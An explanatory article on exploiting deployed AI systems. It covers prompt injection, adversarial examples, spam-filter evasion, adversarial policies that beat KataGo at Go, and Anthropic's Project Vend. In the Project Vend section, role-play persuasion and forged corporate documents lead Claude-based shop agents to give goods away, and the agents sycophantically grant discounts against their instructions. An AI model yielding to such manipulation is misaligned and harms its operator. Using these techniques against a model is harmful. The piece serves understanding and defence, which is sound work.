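# How people find and use weaknesses in deployed AI systems

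## What it means to exploit an AI system

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to filter mail, answer customers, mark essays, set prices and assign work to drivers. Some people who deal with these systems learn how they behave and find ways to exploit them. An exploit is the deliberate use of a system's weakness to get an outcome that its operator did not intend to grant, or the method for doing so. The operator is the company or person who deploys the system and is responsible for it, such as a car dealer or a school that bought the software from somebody else.

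The idea of exploiting a system is older than AI. In *The Big Idea*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes a hack as something that a system permits although its designers neither foresaw nor wanted it. His examples include tax loopholes and airline mileage runs. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives the example of the Massachusetts WinFall lottery, in which several gambling syndicates found a flaw in 2005. Whenever the prize pool passed $2 million, the lottery split it among the players, and a $2 ticket then returned $2.30 on average. Without breaking the rules, a syndicate from MIT bought enough tickets three weeks before the next expected split to trigger it early and avoid sharing the gain with its rivals.

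Schneier's wording needs two changes to fit deployed AI. First, he requires that the designers failed to foresee the trick, but an operator may know a weakness well and deploy the system anyway because nobody has a complete fix. Second, he refers to designers, who often don't work for the business that runs the AI system. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that different organisations often train a generative model, deploy it and build applications on it. We therefore consider the operator's intention here, not the designer's.

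### What falls outside the definition

An exploit of an AI system works through the model, so breaking into the surrounding software does not count. Someone who steals a clerk's password and changes the prices in a shop's database has used a weakness, but the shop's pricing program played no part in it. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction, leaving attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity and covering only those that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A user who talks a chatbot into running a harmful database command can do the same damage as the password thief, but this is an exploit of the AI system because the user reached the database through the model.

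An exploit differs from an accidental failure in that a user causes it deliberately. A shopper who is undercharged because of a pricing program's mistake is just lucky, but if she works out what caused the mistake and comes back to cause it again, she is exploiting it. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) mention a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. Whether that was an exploit depends on what the customer was trying to do, which can't be determined from the wording of the order alone.

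A person can do harm with an AI system that works as intended without exploiting it. For example, a fraudster might ask a writing assistant for a courteous business letter and send it to his victims. He has not exploited the assistant, because its operator lets anyone request such letters. If the operator had set the assistant to refuse certain requests and he found a way around the refusal, that would be an exploit, separate from the wrong he does with the letter afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues call the aim of such an attack misuse enablement, and they use "jailbreak" for a user's attempt to get around restrictions on a model's output.

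### Two borderline people

Suppose a program marks essays and gives credit for rare words whether or not they fit. A student who learns this and stuffs her essay with rare words is exploiting the program, because she collects a mark that the school meant for good writing. A student who reads the marking scheme, sees that it rewards a clear thesis and two pieces of evidence, and deliberately includes both is also writing for the marks. She exploits nothing, because the examiners published the scheme to get essays like hers. A student who learns a model essay by heart and adapts it to the question is harder to classify. One workable test is whether the school, knowing exactly how a student got her mark, would let it stand and leave the marking unchanged.

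A courier who turns down job offers from a dispatch program because they pay less than the petrol costs is not exploiting it. The operator may well dislike her refusals, but the program is designed to let couriers accept or decline. Suppose instead that she declines jobs she would gladly do, because she has noticed that the program treats refusals as a sign of too few couriers and raises the pay. This looks like an exploit because she gets a shortage price without a shortage, although she could fairly call it bargaining. Which it is depends on what the operator intended the higher pay to be for, and outsiders can seldom check that.

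Calling something an exploit means that it goes against the operator's intention. It doesn't settle who is in the right, because that intention can be unfair. Schneier points out that hacks are not necessarily bad. Ice hockey accepted the curved stick, Formula One banned the six-wheeled car, and airlines continued to allow mileage runs but changed their programmes so that the runs earned less.

### Weaknesses of systems that learn

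Many of these systems learned from examples rather than from rules written out by programmers. A system's training distribution is the range of situations in the data or play it learned from. For someone who learned to drive in a warm, flat town, it would be dry roads and gentle slopes. A blind spot is a kind of situation in which an otherwise strong system reliably fails. This driver is excellent in town but slides on one icy hill after another. Blind spots often lie outside the training distribution, where no example ever corrected the error. An unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily a blind spot, since a good driver copes with many roads she has never seen. The amateur who beat a top Go program steered his games into a blind spot.

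An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that the system gets it wrong. A simple example is a metal washer filed down to the size and weight of a coin. A vending machine accepts the washer because it checks only those two properties, but a cashier would hand it back. In a more technical case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs, which caused a sign-recognition program to misread them.

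The vending machine uses size and weight as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the operator cares about, which is whether the coin is real. A measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, a call centre manager who wants helpful service might count calls per hour. Before anyone's pay depends on the count, the clerks who get through many calls are mostly those who know the answers. Once pay does depend on it, a clerk can raise her count by learning the answers or by hanging up early, and hanging up is less work. The count rises but becomes a worse measure of helpfulness. The size of the problem depends on how easy the short cut is, and the proxy remains reliable where the only way to raise the measure is to do the job better.

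### Instructions, and who may give them

Most chatbots run on a language model, a program that learned from a vast amount of text to produce more of it. The operator steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see, such as to be polite and to refuse refunds without a receipt. An AI system that takes actions as well as answering, for example by setting prices or sending orders, is called an agent.

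Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though whoever wrote it had no authority to instruct the model. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the text. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the clerk to hand over the cash in the drawer. A human clerk would refuse, but a language model in the same job may comply. The customer who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar used direct injection. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in a document or web page that the model reads, so the attacker never talks to the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that the victim is often the system's own user.

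Both forms work because the operator's instructions, the user's words and any pages the model looks up all reach the model as text through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website runs what a visitor typed into a form as a command to its database. Programmers learned to prevent that by keeping commands and data apart, but this may not be possible inside a language model. Schneier and Raghavan say that vendors can block individual tricks once someone discovers them, but that no general safeguard is possible with today's models. They call the problem unsolvable in one passage, but their statement in another that nobody knows whether an immune model could exist is easier to defend.

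Red teaming is testing a system by having people or programs attack it with the operator's consent, much as a shop might hire someone to try to steal from it. Consent separates a tester from a customer who uses the same trick on the same system for gain. But people use the term loosely. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews, defines red teaming of language models as non-malicious and limit-seeking, without mentioning consent. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reserved the term for using one language model to attack another.

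### From mail filters to chatbots

By the early 2000s, spammers were exploiting learned systems on a large scale to sell things by email. Fawcett, writing from Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, described the ongoing contest between spammers and filters in *"In vivo" spam filtering*. Early junk mail had stock subject lines, which filters could easily catch. When filters began to scan the body of the message too, spammers broke up telltale words with stray punctuation or invisible bits of web code, so that filters missed words that readers could still see. Some filters then stripped out the code and counted its presence as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with common English words.

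The padding targeted filters that add up evidence word by word. Suppose such a filter gives "mortgage" 3 points because the word appeared mostly in junk, gives "meeting" −1 because it appeared mostly in real mail, and blocks any message that scores above 2. A message containing "mortgage" scores 3, so the filter blocks it. Adding two words like "meeting" lowers the score to 1, and the message gets through with its advertisement still readable. The operator could lower the threshold, but that would risk blocking more legitimate mail, and Fawcett stresses that losing a legitimate message is usually far worse for the user than seeing an unwanted one.

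*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the academic study of such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could trick filters of this additive type while leaving the message readable. In 2005 spammers moved their text into pictures. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and the spammers then blurred the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters websites use to keep out automated programs. Bursztein reports that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. This kind of attack, on the data from which a system learns, is called poisoning.

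Work on images took a more mathematical turn in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and a group led by Biggio independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial examples. For an image *x*, a classifier *f* and a wrong label *t* of the attacker's choosing, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change δ that produces the wrong label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

Here ‖δ‖₂ measures the overall size of the change. With full access to the model, the attacker can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker pushes the result towards *t*, shift all the pixels a little in that direction, and repeat. The picture can look the same to a person while the classifier's answer changes. Later methods work without access to the model's internals. They need only its answers to queries, typically fewer than 1,000 now, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

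Outside the laboratory, attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. In another case, US prosecutors said a man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

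Language models further reduced the skill needed to exploit a system, because they take ordinary language as input. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* groups its interviewees' strategies under headings that include language, rhetoric and the making of fictions, which are skills that a good talker already has. Schneier and Raghavan list flattery, false urgency and appeals to what everyone else is doing among the tactics that work. Specialists also write programs that search for attacks automatically, but a customer can find attacks without one.

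### How NIST sorts attacks

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025) sorts attacks on machine learning along five dimensions, illustrated here by a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a discount.

| Dimension | Main values | The discount |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive (classifies or forecasts) or generative (produces text, images and the like) | Generative |
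| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Availability, integrity, privacy; for generative systems also misuse | Integrity |
| Attacker's capability | Control of training data, of the model or of material the model reads; or queries alone | Queries alone |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (gray-box), little or none (black-box) | Little or none |

An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system, and an attack on privacy extracts restricted information. An attack on integrity, such as the discount, makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants.

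This classification of technical attacks helps engineers decide what to defend. It doesn't cover how the customer discovered the trick, what she gained, or whether the shop honoured the price. It also fits some everyday conduct awkwardly. The student who used rare words technically mounted an evasion attack, the NIST term for altering an input so that a deployed system misjudges it. The courier who turns down jobs to push up the pay is even harder to classify, because she only presses a button the operator gave her, without altering any data or tampering with a model.

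## Go programs that amateurs can beat

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Computers overtook people in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Today even the best professionals need a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying before the match that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

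About three years earlier, an amateur had beaten a KataGo bot despite giving it a nine-stone handicap. He was a much weaker player than Shin, but he knew of a kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo as open-source software in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. The program combines a neural network with a look-ahead search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then tries out the more likely moves, the opponent's likely replies and the answers to those, and runs the network on each new position. It spends most of its effort on the lines that look best so far. Search effort is usually measured in "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions the search examines. At 4,096 visits per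 move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the moves the search had selected, and its estimated winning chances came closer to the actual results. Its training data therefore consists mainly of positions that arise in these games. Positions that neither side would steer towards are rare in this data, so wrong estimates of them lose almost no training games.

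### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such positions by training a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. The adversary only had to find something that worked against this one opponent, whereas a program that trains against itself has to improve at Go in general. When looking ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use its internal settings. The adversary began with random moves and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so they started it against early, weak versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

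The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The wins relied heavily on a technicality in those rules, which gave KataGo no points for an area where the adversary had left a few stray stones that human players would normally agree to remove as dead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

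The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and obtained a different adversary. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. KataGo did better with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of games at one million visits and 72% at ten million. Each of these two figures comes from only 50 games and could be off by ten points or more. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

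This adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at the game, played the adversary twice and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points.

### What happens on the board

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't legally fill either of them while the other is open.

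The adversary first lets KataGo surround a small cluster of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones join into a ring. The adversary then builds a wall around the ring. The ring does not have two eyes, so it will die unless KataGo acts. If the ring has eight liberties left, a person counting them as the adversary fills them would see the danger with several turns to spare. That person could save the ring, for example by capturing the cluster inside it or breaking through the wall, but KataGo instead plays elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The ring is usually so large that losing it decides the game.

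The search depends on the same network, so it does not save KataGo. If the capture is fifteen moves away and a line of search stops after ten, the line ends in a position that the network rates as safe. The search is also unlikely to explore rescuing moves when the network gives them a low probability. With more visits, some lines reach far enough to include the capture, which fits the fall in the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%.

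Nobody has fully explained why rings in particular cause this. KataGo's developer proposed that the network determines whether a group is alive by a local method, working from each stone to its neighbours, and that this method breaks down on large groups. On a ring, it might count the same things more than once, like someone counting doors in a circular corridor who doesn't notice passing the start. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which closed the ring in one and left it open in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer and differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. This narrows down where the error arises but doesn't show what the network computes there.

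### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine was the Go expert on the research team, and Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. He learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then used it in his own games without computer help. On KGS, a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot on the server at the time. He captured the ring in the game he lost too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it nine stones, a handicap with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

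The team published these results on its own web page, *Human games*, which also lists wins against KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with the same method, so the evidence does not depend only on the team's record of its own member's games.

Pelrine used the attack against other programs more successfully than the adversary did. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because its look-ahead predicted the moves that KataGo would have made. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He knew what he was trying to build and could adjust when the program played differently.

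Shin, one of the best players alive, prepared differently in 2026, planning to avoid fights and protect his 18 points. He said afterwards that KataGo's second move in the first game was so unusual that it made a month of preparation useless. He lost that game, and even after winning the next two he said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start. Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the ring, had won after giving the program nine stones, though the comparison is loose because the two men faced different versions of it on different hardware.

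### Average skill and the worst case

Game theorists have a measure for this kind of weakness. Let u(σ, π) be the share of games that an opponent σ wins against a program π when they take black and white equally often. Two perfect players would each win half. The exploitability of π is how far the best possible opponent can get above that half:

exploitability(π) = max_σ u(σ, π) − ½

Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate the maximum, but any opponent that people find sets a lower limit on it. If the adversary's 97.3% win rate holds when it plays each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5.

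A program's win rate is an average over the opponents it happens to meet. If one opponent in a thousand knew the ring attack and won 97% of the time, KataGo's overall win rate would drop by about a tenth of a percentage point, which no one would notice. So a program with an almost perfect record can still lose almost every game to a particular opponent, and testing it against ordinary players gives little information about which opponents can do this.

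KataGo's results show that Go programs trained with the kind of self-play people use in practice can be exploited, although there were good reasons to expect Go to be an exception. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. An attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can type anything. And because Go is a contest, a program far better than any human has presumably dealt with plenty of hostile play.

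### Three defences and what got past them

Wu responded to the attack within weeks. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where a player was already building a ring. He later added positions that online players had discovered, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, even when that version searched only 32 visits per move. Wang's team then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary was soon using a slightly altered ring to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move.

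In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this contest through later versions of KataGo and then tried two defences of their own. The strongest KataGo at the end of 2023 lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits to a new ring-building adversary. It also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, after which KataGo can't take one back because of the rule against repeating a position. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training. Another adversary, which builds a bigger and more oblong ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

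For the second defence, the researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, then trained KataGo against that adversary, and did this for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, but each new adversary found a variation, often in the size or placing of the stones inside the ring. To a person these variations look much alike and are about equally easy to answer. The ninth adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computing used for the defended program, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained without access to any of the intermediate versions, used under 5% as much computing as the defended program and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore protected KataGo against attacks that used little computing, provided that KataGo was allowed enough search.

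For the third defence, the researchers changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. This was consistent with the suspicion that it evaluated groups locally. The researchers trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. The program was weaker than KataGo but won two of three games against professionals. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played a program of this type, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

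| Defence | Wins for attacks that already existed | Wins for a new attack at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions with a ring | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% |

The middle column overstates how well the defences work, because an attacker who meets a defence will usually revise the attack. Researchers call the revised version an adaptive attack, and they now also use such attacks to test the defences of language models. The right-hand column shows what adaptive attacks achieved here. Undefended KataGo had lost 82% of games even at a million visits. With the first two defences, it lost 56% and 42% at far fewer visits, which is an improvement, but these are still very high loss rates against opponents with a poor grasp of Go.

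Since a different kind of network had the same blind spot, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program's only opponent shares its misjudgements and so never exploits them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computing, because the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side in the nine rounds. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a Go program withstanding a newly trained adversary. Shin's match was not such a test, because he was trying to keep a lead, not to find a blind spot.

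### Exploits that players found unaided

A long computer search found the ring, but players of other games have found comparable weaknesses by themselves. In August 2017 OpenAI had a bot for the one-against-one version of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's main building. The bot beat several leading professionals, one of whom called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at a tournament play it however they liked. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) reports that they played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player lured the computer-controlled foot soldiers on the bot's side into chasing him around the map until there were dozens of them, and the bot's undefended tower eventually fell. In another, the player bought items that made him faster than the bot at the start. The third required quick, accurate attacks in the opening seconds,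 and only strong players managed it.

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, played the full five-against-five game and beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI admitted that it did not know whether the new system had weaknesses like the old one's, and opened it to the public for a few days to find out. The players were therefore more like red teamers than like people cheating a business. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on the system, reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before it had properly begun. Without these games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

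Twenty-nine teams accounted for the program's 42 defeats, and one of them won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, that team avoided the large group fights at which the program excelled. Its players spread out across the map, held back the enemy's foot soldiers so that the program could not easily damage their base, and used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Once the program's main building was exposed, they destroyed it quickly, because the program was slow to defend it. Meanwhile, other players used Reddit and Discord to share what they learned.

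In GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concludes from this that nobody found the sort of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. The winners' skill supports him, since the 115 people who beat the program in competitive games had an average rating of 6,500, far above that of an ordinary player. But ten straight wins with a consistent strategy look like a method rather than luck, and the public had barely four days to find and copy it. A longer trial might have shown whether weaker teams could learn the method, as they could have learned Pelrine's, or whether it needed experts to carry it out.

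Chess players were exploiting weaknesses in programs before the top ones used neural networks. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, beat Rybka, then the top chess program, in a game with three minutes per side. SamCopeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* explains that Nakamura blocked the position so that neither side could make progress, and twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. This put Rybka ahead by the usual count of material. Chess has a rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a program that rates its position as winning will play almost any move to avoid a draw. Rybka broke the deadlock to avoid one, and lost. The game lasted 271 moves, which left Nakamura an average of about two-thirds of a second for each.

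Nakamura also profited from blocked positions without winning. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) relays a reader's account of him deliberately giving up material online to reach a blockade and then a draw. The computer was rated 3600 and Nakamura about 3300. Under the standard Elo formula, a player 300 points behind should score 1 / (1 + 10^(300/400)), or about 0.15 points per game. A draw counts as 0.5, so each one raised his rating. Rybka had a blind spot even though its programmer had written and tuned the rules it used to judge positions.

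### Whether it matters that a program found the ring

The KataGo case is limited evidence of what people can do to AI systems, because a machine discovered the weakness. KataGo was in heavy use for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring in that time. Their adversary needed the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computing on a single data-centre graphics processor. A person working alone might never have found the weakness, whereas the Dota players needed only a few days of trying things out.

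But someone only has to discover a method once. After that, Pelrine could learn it from game records, and online players found new kinds of ring without the adversary's help. Wu then had to add some of these to KataGo's training. People also contributed to the original discovery. The team started the project because Michael Dennis, one of the paper's authors, had constructed a board position that confused KataGo.

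Using a program to find weaknesses also puts more systems at risk, because a method found on one system can work on another. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo to train their adversary against, which is easy to get because the software is free. FineArt, made by the Chinese company Tencent, is not open to inspection in that way, but human players beat it with the method the adversary had learned against KataGo.

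## Shops run by AI agents and the customers who talked them into losses

In spring 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude language models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It ran the experiment, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a start-up that lets AI agents run businesses to see what goes wrong. The shop lost money, partly because the staff talked the agent into discounts and free goods. They only had to send chat messages, whereas finding the ring that beats KataGo took an attacking program and a great deal of computing.

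### What the agent controlled

*Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the first phase, describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. In the system prompt, the experimenters told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

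Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. It could search the web, change checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for its context window, the amount of text a language model can process at once.

Andon Labs' employees did the physical work of restocking the fridge and charged the shop an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

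### Discounts, gifts and metal cubes

Customers asked Claudius for discounts over Slack, and it gave out many discount codes. Other customers then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point. It announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

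A discount that almost everyone gets is effectively a lower price. If Claudius paid $3 for a drink and listed it at $3.75, a customer with 25% off would pay $2.81, and the shop would lose 19 cents on the sale.

An employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube set off a run of orders for what Claudius came to call specialty metal items. It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and often sold them for less than it had paid. The shop's worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes that it would sell at a loss. Employees didn't have to deceive Claudius to cause these losses, and only those who knew it wasn't checking costs were exploiting it.

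Staff also tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances, but Claudius refused. It turned down dangerous requests far more reliably than requests that were only bad for business.

### Eagerness to please

Anthropic tentatively suggests that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests immediately. Andon Labs saw the same tendency in other models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, six language models and more than 500 users, and describes all the agents as very sycophantic, going to great lengths to satisfy whoever was talking to them. Some gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

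Developers train chatbots largely on people's judgements of individual replies, and people tend to like replies that give them what they asked for. When a chatbot runs a shop, a customer who gets what they want is pleased at once, but the cost shows up later in the accounts, and no one in the conversation complains about it.

In the most extreme case Andon Labs describes, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a "Happy Hour" and priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer proposed to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first calculated that he should get $1,000 of credit, but raised the figure to $50,000 when he asked it to redo the sum. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, which left him with almost $49,000 of credit without spending any money. After someone questioned whether the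 Happy Hour was affordable, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders, so the shop probably never incurred most of this loss.

A customer had earlier asked the same agent to put scores for trust and business in every message. Andon Labs noticed that the agent seemed to work much harder at raising these scores than at making money. The customer had in effect given the agent a new proxy for success, which went up whenever the agent was generous.

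Some of the bad trading seems to come from poor business sense rather than eagerness to please. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, Claudius only said that it would keep the request in mind. An agent that was only eager to please would have ordered the drink. Claudius also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free. But Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking whether a plan was feasible helped, which suggests that the agents could judge a bad deal better than they usually did when a customer was pressing them.

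### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a better-run business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could collect payment before ordering, but a person still had to make the purchases. The shop now rarely lost money in a given week, and it opened branches in New York and London.

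Anthropic said one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to a customer who asked for it. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash with the title of CEO. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to ask it before making financial concessions. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash denied over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these can cost more than the discounts they replaced. If an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10, the shop still makes $2 after a 20% discount, but it loses $6 if it gives a full refund to a customer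 who keeps the item.

It is unclear whether Cash caused even the 80% fall in discounts. Anthropic kept changing the models, prompts and tools during those months, and it says better prompts helped curb discounts. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite having Cash as CEO.

It attributes this to Cash and Claudius running on the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. A second check is most useful when the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose that each of two managers wrongly approves one bad request in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad request in 25 gets past both, but if they have learned the same habits, a story that persuades one will usually persuade the other, and the share stays close to one in five. Cash was also in a weak position because customers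 had often already talked Claudius into supporting the requests it sent to Cash. Self-play may have had a similar defect in Go.

In one case, an engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Neither Claudius nor Cash objected, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds. Then another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise. The company attributes this partly to a clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

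### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had lost some of their interest in tricking Claudius, so the company offered the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose staff would be new testers. Joanna Stern, a technology columnist there, ran it for three weeks from mid-November. In her account, republished by the Greek news site To Vima, she describes the shop as a cabinet with a fridge attached and no locks or sensors. She stocked it herself, and payment was on the honour system.

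The trial began with the older version of Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. According to Futurism, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Stern then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After several hours and more than 140 messages, it announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", with everything free. Stern says this was meant to last a day, but the announcement quoted by Futurism says two hours. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it had broken a company rule, which he had made up, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging, and Claudius set every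 price to zero.

Around the same time, Claudius approved buying a PlayStation 5 after someone told it the console would be useful for marketing. It also approved buying a live fish and several bottles of wine. Everything arrived, and Claudius gave it all away.

After a week, the newsroom got the newer version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash in charge. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Long then came back with a forged document that described the business as a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose purposes included bringing fun to the *Journal*'s staff. She added forged minutes of a board meeting that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and the two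 agents discussed it. Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

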